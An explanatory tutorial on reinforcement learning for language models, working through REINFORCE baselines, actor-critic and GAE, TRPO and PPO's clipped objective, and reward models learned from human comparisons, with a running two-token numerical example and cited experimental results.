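Suppose a single weight $\theta$ sets the probability of "Sure" through the logistic function, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, and the second-token probabilities stay fixed. At $p = 0.5$, the gradient of the log-probability is $1 - p = +0.5$ when the model writes "Sure" and $-p = -0.5$ when it writes "No". Each sampled reply gives one estimate of the gradient for this weight:

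| Reply | Probability | Return | Estimate | Estimate after subtracting 0.48 from the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | 0.30 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.26 |
| Sure way | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | −0.24 |
| No way | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| No thing | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | +0.24 |
| Average | | 0.48 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Differentiating $J = 0.60p + 0.36(1-p)$ directly with respect to $\theta$ gives the same average, $0.24\,p(1-p) = 0.06$. But the standard deviation of a single estimate is five times this average. A reply of "No way" pushes the model towards "No" because 0.4 is positive, and the method relies on enough "Sure thing" replies to outweigh that push.

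Gradient estimates get noisier as episodes get longer. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) explains that the return mixes the effect of one action with the effects of all the actions before and after it. In a 500-token reply with one final score, plain REINFORCE raises or lowers the probabilities of all 500 tokens together. Williams found this episodic form of REINFORCE "especially slow" for the same reason.

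The last column of the table shows the standard remedy, which is to subtract a *baseline* $b(s)$ from the return. The baseline may depend on the state but not on the action. Its average contribution to the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[b(s)\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$
$$= b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

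The probabilities always add up to 1, so the baseline's effects on the different actions cancel on average. In the example, subtracting 0.48 leaves the average at 0.06 but cuts the variance by nearly two thirds, so about a third as many samples give the same accuracy. "No way" now counts slightly against "No" because its reward was below average.

The proof holds for any baseline, so it does not help to choose one. Williams reported that a baseline which tracks recent rewards can greatly speed up learning and sometimes changes the outcome. If all rewards are positive and the baseline is zero, a unit with two possible outputs follows a biased random walk and can settle on the worse one. A baseline between the two rewards makes every step go towards the better output. The average reward is not generally the baseline that minimises the variance, but the one that does is harder to estimate and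 brought only a slight improvement in early simulations. Some later RLHF methods instead use the average reward of other replies to the same prompt.

### The critic, and the advantage actor-critic

The average return can differ greatly between states. It is 0.60 after "Sure" and 0.36 after "No", so for the second token a single baseline of 0.48 is too low after "Sure" and too high after "No". A natural choice of baseline for each state is the critic's prediction of the state value $V(s)$. The policy paired with this critic is called the *actor*. The return minus the critic's prediction, $G_t - V(s_t)$, is a noisy estimate of the advantage $A(s_t, a_t)$, because $G_t$ averages to $Q(s_t, a_t)$.

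Actor-critic methods date from the early 1980s. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made one work on Atari with deep networks. Replay memory was not an option, because the policy gradient needs on-policy data. Their algorithm, *asynchronous advantage actor-critic* (A3C), gets its variety from 16 copies of the game running in parallel on one machine. Each copy has a worker that repeats the following steps:

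1. It fetches the latest shared weights and takes five actions, or fewer if the game ends.
2. It sets a running return $R$ to 0 if the game has ended, and otherwise to the critic's estimate for the state it has reached.
3. It works backwards through the segment. At each step it replaces $R$ with $r_t + \gamma R$, adds $(R - V(s_t))\,\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ to the policy's gradient, and adds the gradient of $(R - V(s_t))^2$ to the critic's.
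4. It applies the accumulated gradients to the shared weights without waiting for the other workers.

The actor and critic share all their layers except the last, which has one output per action for the policy and one output for the value. The objective also includes a small bonus for the policy's *entropy*, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \pi(a \mid s)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus discourages the policy from settling on one action before it has tried the others.

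Mnih and colleagues compared A3C with DQN and its successors on 57 Atari games. The scores are on the same scale as Double DQN's above, where 100% is the human level:

| Agent | Training | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 8 days, GPU | 122% | 48% |
| Double DQN | 8 days, GPU | 333% | 111% |
| DQN with prioritised replay | 8 days, GPU | 464% | 128% |
| A3C | 1 day, 16 CPU cores | 344% | 68% |
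| A3C | 4 days, 16 CPU cores | 497% | 117% |
| A3C with a recurrent layer | 4 days, 16 CPU cores | 623% | 113% |

A3C has the best mean, with half the training time and no GPU, but prioritised replay has the best median. A few very high scores raise A3C's mean. The recurrent version scored 23,846 on Space Invaders, against 2,629 for Double DQN. However, it scored near zero on Freeway and below zero on Enduro, both games that Double DQN had learned to play.

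The asynchrony turned out not to matter. OpenAI released a synchronous version, A2C, which waits for every worker to finish its segment, averages their gradients and takes one step. It performed better than OpenAI's asynchronous implementations and made better use of GPUs, which work best on large batches.

### Generalised advantage estimation

A3C's five-step segments are one compromise between actual rewards and the critic's predictions. Schulman and colleagues found a smoother one, *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE). It is built from the one-step error:

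$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This measures how much better things look after the action than before it. With a perfect critic, $\delta_t$ is already an unbiased estimate of the advantage. GAE adds up the errors from step $t$ onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ per step, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\, \delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

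Programs compute the advantage estimate backwards from the end of the episode, as $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$. At $\lambda = 0$, only the first error, $\delta_t$, remains, and the estimate depends heavily on the critic. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's intermediate values cancel in pairs and leave $G_t - V(s_t)$, the actual return minus a baseline. Values of $\lambda$ in between give a weighted average of one-step, two-step and longer estimates.

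Take the sampled reply "Sure thing", with $V(\text{start}) = 0.48$, $V(\text{Sure}) = 0.60$ and no discounting. The reward is 0 for "Sure" and 1 for "thing", after which the episode is over and there is no further value to add:

$$\delta_0 = 0 + 0.60 - 0.48 = 0.12, \qquad \delta_1 = 1 + 0 - 0.60 = 0.40$$

The estimated advantage of "thing" is 0.40 for any $\lambda$. The estimated advantage of "Sure" is $0.12 + 0.40\lambda$, which gives 0.12 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.50 at $\lambda = 0.95$ and 0.52 at $\lambda = 1$. The true advantage of "Sure" is 0.12, and the excess is credit for the second token, which happened to be the right one. When the model writes "Sure way" instead, $\delta_1$ is −0.60 and "Sure" gets too little credit, so the errors cancel over many samples.

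A low $\lambda$ looks better so far, but only because the critic is exactly right. Suppose it puts $V(\text{Sure})$ at 0.90 instead of 0.60:

| λ | "Sure" in "Sure thing" | "Sure" in "Sure way" | Average over both | Average if the critic puts V(Sure) at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0.12 | 0.135 |
| 1 | 0.52 | −0.48 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

At $\lambda = 0$, the critic's whole error of 0.30 enters the advantage. At $\lambda = 0.95$, only 5% of it does, and at $\lambda = 1$ none does, but the advantage is then noisiest. An error in $V(\text{start})$ would not bias the policy gradient at any $\lambda$, because that value acts only as a baseline for the first token.

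With two tokens, $\lambda = 0.95$ reduces noise only slightly compared with $\lambda = 1$. The reduction is larger in long episodes, where the weight on an error falls to 36% after 20 steps and 0.6% after 100. Because of this decay, if a 500-token reply gets one score at the end, that score affects the updates for the opening tokens almost entirely through the critic's estimates, so those updates are of little use until the critic is reasonably good.

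Schulman and colleagues tested GAE on simulated robots that learned to walk, run and stand up. Values of $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best across the tasks, and the best range for a two-legged robot with 10 motors was 0.96 to 0.99. Setting $\lambda = 0$ caused too much bias and poor performance. An intermediate value did not always help, since 0.96 and 1 did about equally well on the standing-up task. They also found that $\lambda$ could be well below $\gamma$. Discounting biases the gradient of the undiscounted return even with a perfect critic, while a low $\lambda$ does so only when the critic is wrong.

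The program should compute the advantages before it trains the critic on the same batch. If the critic first fitted the batch perfectly, every $\delta_t$ would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

### How a critic differs from a Q-network

A critic and a Q-network both learn by minimising a squared error, usually against bootstrapped targets. Schulman and colleagues instead trained their critic on actual returns, and saw no difference when they tried partly bootstrapped targets. Mnih and colleagues also ran a multi-step version of Q-learning. Its targets differ from A3C's only in the estimate at the end of the segment, which is $\max_a Q(s,a)$ for Q-learning and $V(s)$ for A3C's critic.

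Without the maximum, the critic learns a different quantity. The value of a fixed policy satisfies its own Bellman equation, which averages over the policy's actions:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s') \Big]$$

In the example, the critic learns that "Sure" is worth 0.60, whereas Q-learning would learn 1. A critic can still be wrong, but it avoids the overestimation caused by taking the maximum. The deadly triad is also less of a threat, because the data come from the current policy.

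The critic does not choose actions either. It affects training only through the advantages, and the finished agent runs without it. At $\lambda = 1$, a bad critic only slows learning, while an agent that relies on a bad Q-network to choose its actions plays badly. The critic needs only one output per state, where a Q-network would need 100,000 if the actions were 100,000 tokens. Schulman and colleagues also prefer $V$ to $Q$ here because $V$ has fewer inputs, which makes it easier to learn, and because raising $\lambda$ can then reduce the bias. They expected an advantage taken from a learned $Q$ to have the same large bias as $\lambda = 0$.

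Sutton and colleagues proved that a policy gradient method with a learned value function can converge to a locally optimal policy, though that policy may be far from the best one. Researchers had already shown that Q-learning, by contrast, could fail to converge even on simple problems. The policy gradient proof requires the value function to match the form of the policy, a condition that perhaps only linear functions meet, so it does not cover the deep critics that A3C and RLHF use.

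### One step per batch

The policy gradient is an average over episodes generated by the current policy. After one update, the batch comes from the previous policy, so averaging over it no longer gives a valid estimate of the gradient. The proof that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged also no longer applies, because it assumes that the current policy chose the actions.

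Suppose the learner in the single-weight example keeps reusing its original batch, in which half the replies begin with "Sure". With raw returns, the probability of "Sure" stops rising at 0.625, where the updates from "Sure thing" and "No way" cancel out, even though a higher probability would give a higher average return. With the baseline of 0.48 subtracted, the gradient estimated from the old batch stays at 0.06 however far the policy moves, so the updates don't shrink as they should. The true gradient has fallen to about 0.02 by the time the probability reaches 0.9.

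Taking one step and then discarding the batch is safe but requires a lot of data. The two-legged robot needed 1,000 policy updates, each using 50,000 simulated time steps, without reusing earlier data as DQN does through replay memory. Training a language model this way requires generating and scoring new replies for every batch. Reweighting the old samples can correct for the change in policy, but Lambert notes that the updates can become destructively large once the old and new policies differ too much.

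## Keeping each update small: Proximal Policy Optimisation

An algorithm that takes several gradient steps on the same batch has to correct for the change in policy and keep that change small.

### The surrogate objective

The correction is a weight on each sampled action, the *probability ratio*:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch, with weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$, and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the policy in training, with weights $\theta$. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose an action, that action counts double. The average of the weighted advantages is the *surrogate objective*, which stands in for the true gain in return:

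$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho_t(\theta)\, \hat{A}_t\big]$$

Before the first step every ratio is 1, and the gradient of the surrogate is the ordinary policy gradient.

In the two-token example, suppose an update raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.5 to 0.6. The ratio is 1.2 for "Sure" and 0.8 for "No", and their advantages are +0.12 and −0.12, so

$$L = 0.5 \times 1.2 \times 0.12 - 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.12 = 0.024$$

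This exactly matches the true gain, from 0.480 to 0.504, because only the first token's probabilities changed. The ratio corrects for how often the new policy chooses an action in a given state, but not for how often it reaches that state.

Now suppose an update makes "thing" certain after "Sure", but also cuts the probability of "Sure" from 0.5 to 0.1. The improved second token adds $0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.20$ to the surrogate, because the old policy wrote "Sure" half the time. Making "Sure" less likely subtracts 0.096. The surrogate therefore predicts a gain of 0.104, but the true return falls from 0.48 to $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.36 = 0.424$, because the new policy seldom writes "Sure" and so seldom benefits from the improved second token.

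### Trust region policy optimisation

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a limit on how wrong the surrogate can be. If $L$ adds up the weighted advantages over a whole discounted episode, then

$$J(\theta) \ge J(\theta_{\text{old}}) + L(\theta) - C \max_s D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma \max |A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

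When the policy does not change, the right-hand side equals the current return. A policy that maximises the right-hand side therefore cannot be worse than the current one, and repeating the procedure never lowers the return, provided the advantages are exact. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) starts from a version of this result to train agents built on language models.

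The bound is far too conservative to use directly. With a discount of 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, $C$ is 39,600. Changing the probabilities of two equally likely actions to 0.6 and 0.4 in every state would then incur a penalty of about 800, but could raise the surrogate by at most 20. With no discounting, which is usual for text, $C$ is infinite.

*Trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO) replaces the penalty with a constraint on the average KL divergence over the states in the batch:

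$$\text{maximise } L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big] \le \delta$$

Policies that satisfy the constraint form the *trust region*, where the surrogate is supposed to be reliable. In the robot experiments $\delta$ was 0.01, which on the first token alone would let "Sure" rise from 0.5 to about 0.57. Each update takes four steps:

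1. The program computes the gradient of the surrogate.
2. It adjusts the direction of the step to allow for how strongly each weight affects the policy. This takes about ten rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which solves large systems of equations approximately.
3. It calculates the longest step in that direction that should keep the divergence within $\delta$.
4. It tries that step and shortens it until the surrogate improves and the measured divergence is within the limit.

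Without the last step, the program occasionally made an update so large that it ruined the policy. With it, TRPO taught simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, while a similar method with a fixed penalty never taught them to hop or walk forwards. Schulman and colleagues also ran TRPO once on each of the seven Atari games from the first DQN paper. The simpler of its two versions beat DQN on four of them, but scored 11 on Breakout, where DQN scored 168.

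The disadvantage of TRPO is its complexity. Each conjugate gradient round takes about as much computation as a gradient, so a naive program would spend over 90% of its computation on these rounds. Schulman and colleagues reduced this by using only a tenth of the data for them. Sun and Ellis (2023), in *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies*, still describe TRPO as computationally intensive and replace the trust region with a different constraint that preserves the guarantee. The PPO paper raises a more practical objection, that TRPO doesn't work with dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) or with a policy and critic that share layers.

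### The clipped objective, case by case

PPO uses ordinary gradient steps and builds the caution into the objective:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces a ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$ and a ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2, and each sample falls into one of four cases:

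| Advantage | Ratio | Term in the objective | Effect on the action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Up to 1.2 | $\rho \hat{A}$ | Raises it |
| Positive | Above 1.2 | $1.2 \hat{A}$ | None |
| Negative | At least 0.8 | $\rho \hat{A}$ | Lowers it |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | $0.8 \hat{A}$ | None |

Suppose the first few steps on a batch raise the probability of "Sure" from 0.5 to 0.65, so $\rho = 1.3$. In a reply where "Sure" has an estimated advantage of +0.5, the unclipped term is $1.3 \times 0.5 = 0.65$ and the clipped term is $1.2 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. The minimum is 0.6 and stays there if the probability rises further, so this reply contributes no gradient.

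In a reply where "Sure" has an estimated advantage of −0.5, the unclipped term is −0.65 and the clipped term is −0.6. The minimum is −0.65, which still depends on the ratio, so its gradient lowers the probability of "Sure". PPO takes the minimum because, with the clip alone, the term would stay at −0.6 and the reply could not correct the earlier increase in that probability. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, tried PPO without the minimum on simulated robots, and it failed on every task.

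Both kinds of reply occur in the same batch. If the four possible replies appear in their expected proportions and the advantage is the return minus 0.48, their combined gradient raises the probability of "Sure" until it reaches 0.6. Beyond 0.6, "Sure thing" has a positive advantage and a ratio above 1.2, and both replies that begin with "No" have negative advantages and ratios below 0.8, so these three replies no longer contribute a gradient. Only "Sure way" still does, and it lowers the probability of "Sure". The objective therefore peaks at exactly 0.6, and the next batch starts from that probability.

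In this example, the clip only slows learning, because "Sure" is the better token and the surrogate is exact when only the first token changes. Clipping helps when the surrogate is inaccurate, or when a small batch contains mostly lucky or unlucky replies.

### Why the clip does not bound the policy

Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio further from 1, but does not limit how far the ratio moves. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns against treating clipping as a hard trust region or a safety guarantee. All the ratios start at 1, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, and a high learning rate can move ratios outside the clipping range in that step.

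Later steps can push a ratio that is already outside the clipping range further out. A sample beyond the limit contributes no gradient, but the other samples still change the shared weights. Wang and colleagues found that the gradient from the whole batch was pushing the ratio further out of range in 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task. Optimisers with momentum add to the problem by carrying part of each step's direction into the next. With the upper limit at 1.2, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on all the robot tasks. On three of the tasks, over 30% of ratios ended outside the clipping range.

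Keeping the ratio within the limits does not guarantee a small KL divergence. Suppose the first token could be "Sure", "No" or "Maybe", with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the sampled token was "Sure". An update could leave "Sure" at 0.5 while cutting "Maybe" to 0.0001 and raising "No" to make up the difference. The ratio for the sampled token would be 1, but the divergence would be about 1.4, more than a hundred times TRPO's limit. Wang and colleagues proved that with three or more actions, the divergence can grow without bound in this way.

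Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, reply that this is an extreme case involving a single sample. Over a large batch, half the average of $|\rho - 1|$ equals the total variation distance, another measure of the difference between two policies. Clipping therefore does limit the change if it keeps most ratios near 1.

Many implementations also measure the KL divergence from the old policy directly as they reuse the batch, and stop when it exceeds a set limit. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping early: it bounds how far the policy can drift during reuse, and it keeps most ratios near 1, so the clip, which biases the gradient by dropping some samples and not others, is active less often.

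### The full loss and the training loop

If the policy and critic share a network, PPO trains both with one objective, which it maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L_t^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) - c_1 \big(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{target}}\big)^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\Big]$$

The second term is the critic's squared error, and the third is an entropy bonus like A3C's. On Atari, Schulman and colleagues set $c_1$ to 1 and $c_2$ to 0.01. On the robot tasks they used separate networks and no entropy bonus. The algorithm repeats these steps:

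1. Several copies of the environment, $N$ in all, run the current policy for $T$ steps each.
2. The program estimates an advantage for every step, usually with GAE, and stores the probability that the policy gave to each action.
3. It shuffles the $NT$ steps, divides them into minibatches and takes a gradient step on each one.
4. It repeats the previous step for $K$ passes, or *epochs*, over the same data.
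5. It discards the batch, and the updated policy becomes the old policy for the next one.

The amount of reuse varies greatly between tasks. On the robot tasks, each batch had 2,048 steps and was used for 10 epochs with minibatches of 64, which gives 320 gradient steps per batch. On Atari, eight copies of the game ran for 128 steps each, and three epochs with minibatches of 256 give only 12 gradient steps per batch. The Atari runs also started with a tighter $\epsilon$ of 0.1 and reduced it to zero during training, together with the learning rate.

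### The experiments of 2017

Schulman and colleagues first compared the clip with the alternative that TRPO's theory suggests, a penalty on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. This penalty is different from the one RLHF uses for moving away from a reference model. They tested a fixed penalty strength $\beta$ and an adaptive one, which doubled after an update if the divergence was more than 1.5 times a target and halved if it was less than the target divided by 1.5.

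The test used seven simulated robot tasks with three runs on each. A score of 0 represents a random policy and 1 the best result on that task.

| Objective | Settings | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, **0.82**, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | Target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, **0.74**, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, **0.72**, 0.69 |

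Reusing a batch without limiting the size of the update performed very badly, although the average score was negative only because of one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah. The evidence for clipping over a penalty is weaker. Clipping had the best score, but with $\epsilon = 0.3$ it scored lower than the best setting of either kind of penalty. The experiment also used the same tasks to choose the settings and to compare the methods, and three runs per task is few for an algorithm whose results vary a lot.

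With $\epsilon = 0.2$, PPO also beat TRPO, A2C and several other methods on almost all of the seven tasks. In a separate demonstration, it trained a simulated humanoid to run towards a moving target and get up while cubes were thrown at it.

On 49 Atari games, Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with A2C and with ACER, an actor-critic method that reuses old experience from a replay memory. They counted the games that each method won:

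| Measure | PPO | ACER | A2C | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward over all of training | 30 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward over the last 100 episodes | 19 | 28 | 1 | 1 |

PPO generally learned faster, but ACER more often finished with the better policy. Some margins were very large, with PPO scoring 9,929 to ACER's 50 on Kangaroo, and ACER scoring 37,802 to PPO's 2,933 on Gopher. The main argument for PPO on Atari was therefore that it performed about as well as ACER and was much simpler.

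The comparison did not include DQN. DQN's published scores are not directly comparable with PPO's, because PPO trained on 40 million frames of each game and DQN's 2015 results used 200 million.

### What makes PPO work

PPO's success could come from the clip or from the many small choices in its code. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identifies nine such choices in OpenAI's standard implementation that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the code divides rewards by a running measure of their spread, normalises the observations, lowers the learning rate over time and starts the network from specially scaled weights.

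To separate the two explanations, Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO without these additions and TRPO with them. They also trained a version of PPO that kept additions of this kind but had no clip. The table gives average rewards on three robot tasks, with at least 80 trained agents behind each number:

| Algorithm | Code-level additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
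| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the clip | Yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

With the code additions, TRPO came close to PPO on Hopper and clearly beat it on Humanoid. On Walker2d, the additions changed the average reward by up to 557 points, while switching between PPO and TRPO changed it by at most 242. Most of PPO's apparent advantage over TRPO therefore came from these additions.

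PPO without the clip also beat plain PPO without the additions on all three tasks. This is weaker evidence that PPO doesn't need the clip, because removing it lowered the score on Walker2d by about 400 points compared with standard PPO. The version without the clip was also tuned by searching over combinations of additions, while standard PPO kept OpenAI's combination.

Wang and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a reply to an earlier paper by the same group. When they removed the clip, or loosened it to $\epsilon = 0.6$, performance collapsed on all their robot tasks. Learning rates may explain much of the disagreement. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each algorithm, and the best rates without the clip were one-fifth to one-eighth of those for standard PPO. Small steps can keep the policy close to the old one without a clip. The clip seems to allow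 larger steps, and performance seems to collapse when the clip is removed but the steps stay large.

Engstrom and colleagues' measurements also suggest that the average change in the policy matters more than the largest changes. In both versions of PPO that they measured, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit, but the mean KL divergence stayed small. TRPO's largest ratios also exceeded the limit.

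In a much larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues put more than 50 implementation choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five robot tasks. PPO's clipped objective did best on four tasks and was among the best on the fifth. The ordinary policy gradient did worse on all five, probably because it cannot handle data from an older policy. This supports PPO's objective more strongly than the 2020 comparison with TRPO does, but TRPO was not among the six objectives tested. All the agents started from settings close to PPO's defaults, which may have favoured PPO.

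The study's results also support Engstrom and colleagues' finding that small choices matter. Shrinking the initial weights in the policy's last layer, so that the robot's first actions hardly depended on what it observed, improved performance on Humanoid by 66%. Normalising observations was essential on four of the five tasks. But one of OpenAI's additions, a PPO-style clip on the critic's loss, hurt performance at every setting. Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend starting with $\epsilon = 0.25$, making several passes over each batch, and recalculating the advantages before each pass because they go out of date as the critic changes. These recommendations are based on experiments on robot tasks with small networks and may not carry over to other problems.

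Later work has tried to improve on the clip. Wang and colleagues' version, Truly PPO, penalises the KL divergence once it passes a threshold. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the previous one, whereas the clip only stops pushing it further away. Truly PPO's average reward was 25% higher than PPO's on Walker2d and 15% higher on Hopper, but slightly lower on a swimming task.

The size of PPO's updates may also be wrong even when their direction is good. A larger $\epsilon$ permits larger updates but makes their direction less reliable. Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, separated the two effects by letting PPO finish with a batch and then multiplying the whole change in the weights by a constant. This improved scores by 5% to 10% on two of three sets of tasks, even against a version of PPO tuned with 600 trials per task, but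 made no improvement on the third, the simplified Atari games of MinAtar. Tan and colleagues also note that the clipped objective has a theoretical justification separate from TRPO's. Under a framework called mirror learning, it is guaranteed to improve steadily and converge, even though it defines no formal trust region.

Xie and colleagues replaced the clip with a penalty on the squared distance of the ratio from 1:

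$$\rho \hat{A} - \frac{|\hat{A}|}{2\epsilon}(\rho - 1)^2$$

For a positive advantage, this term peaks at $\rho = 1 + \epsilon$ and then falls. In the example where "Sure" has a ratio of 1.3 and an advantage of +0.5, PPO's term has a slope of zero. This term has a slope of −0.25, which pulls the ratio back towards 1.2.

The difference was greatest in deeper networks. With three layers in the policy network, PPO still earned higher returns than the new objective on three of six robot tasks. With seven layers, PPO earned lower returns on all six. Its average ratio deviation, $|\rho - 1|$, peaked at between 113 and 4,019, while the new objective kept the deviation below 0.2. Xie and colleagues did not retune either algorithm for the deeper networks, so a lower learning rate might have prevented some of PPO's collapse.

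## Replacing the game score with human comparisons

DQN, A2C, TRPO and PPO all need a reward. An Atari emulator supplies one, but there is no formula for how well a robot has scrambled an egg. People could score the agent's actions themselves, and Lambert describes an early method, TAMER, that learned a reward model from such scores. This is expensive, however, because a deep network may need thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead had people compare pairs of short clips covering less than 1% of the agent's experience, and trained a reward model on those comparisons to score the rest.

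### The training loop

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to maximise the predicted reward.
2. The program takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
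3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

The agent always uses the latest reward model, so its reward changes during training. The first comparisons show an untrained agent acting at random. Later comparisons are less frequent, with the number per step falling by about half when the agent's total steps double. This gives the agent a usable reward early on and leaves some labels for behaviour it learns later.

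Christiano and colleagues chose which pairs to ask people about by training three reward models on different samples of the data and picking the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

The people were mostly contractors who were given a short description of the task and took three to five seconds per comparison. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Very short clips were inefficient because people needed a moment to understand what they were seeing.

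To remove other clues to the reward, Christiano and colleagues covered the score on the screen with a black patch and hid the ends of episodes from the agent. If the agent could see that a game stops when the player dies, it could learn from this that dying matters.

### From comparisons to a reward

The reward model $\hat{r}$ gives each step a number, and the score of a clip $\sigma$ is the sum over its steps, $\hat{R}(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t, a_t)$. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first clip:

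$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{R}(\sigma^1) - \hat{R}(\sigma^2))}}$$

Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. In the two-token example, "Sure thing" has a reward of 1.0 and "No way" has 0.4. The difference is 0.6, so people should prefer "Sure thing" with probability $1/(1 + e^{-0.6})$, or about 65% of the time.

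Training runs this calculation backwards, from choices to scores. It minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \ln P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \ln P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\big]$$

where $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$ if the person chose the first clip, the reverse if they chose the second, and both are 0.5 for a tie. With scores of 1.0 and 0.4, a choice of "Sure thing" costs 0.44 and a choice of "No way" costs 1.04. Each choice of "Sure thing" pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.35, and each choice of "No way" pushes them together with a force of 0.65. If people choose "Sure thing" 65% of the time, the two forces cancel. If they choose it 80% of the time, the scores move apart until the difference is $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$.

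People also sometimes press the wrong key. Under the plain formula, if two clips' scores differ by 10 and someone picks the lower-scoring one, the loss is 10, which can distort the reward model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability from $P$ to $0.9P + 0.05$ and limits the loss from any single comparison to about 3.

The person judges a whole clip, but the reward model has to assign a value to every step. It can learn which events people like from comparisons of many clips that share some events and not others. For text, Lambert describes the standard reward model as a language model with an extra layer that outputs one score for the whole reply, at the last token. The loss is $-\ln \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ is the score of the reply the person chose, $r_r$ is the score of the one they rejected, and $\sigma$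 now stands for the logistic function. Developers usually make only one training pass over the comparisons, to avoid overfitting.

According to Lambert, most preference tuning still relies on Bradley–Terry models. In robotics, *PrefO2O* (2026) uses the same clip comparisons, formula and loss as the 2017 work.

### Why the reward needs normalising

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to both leaves the prediction at 65%, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) points out that adding a constant to every return does not change which policy is best. A constant added at every step can change the best policy if episodes vary in length, because longer episodes collect more of it. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem when they hid the ends of episodes.

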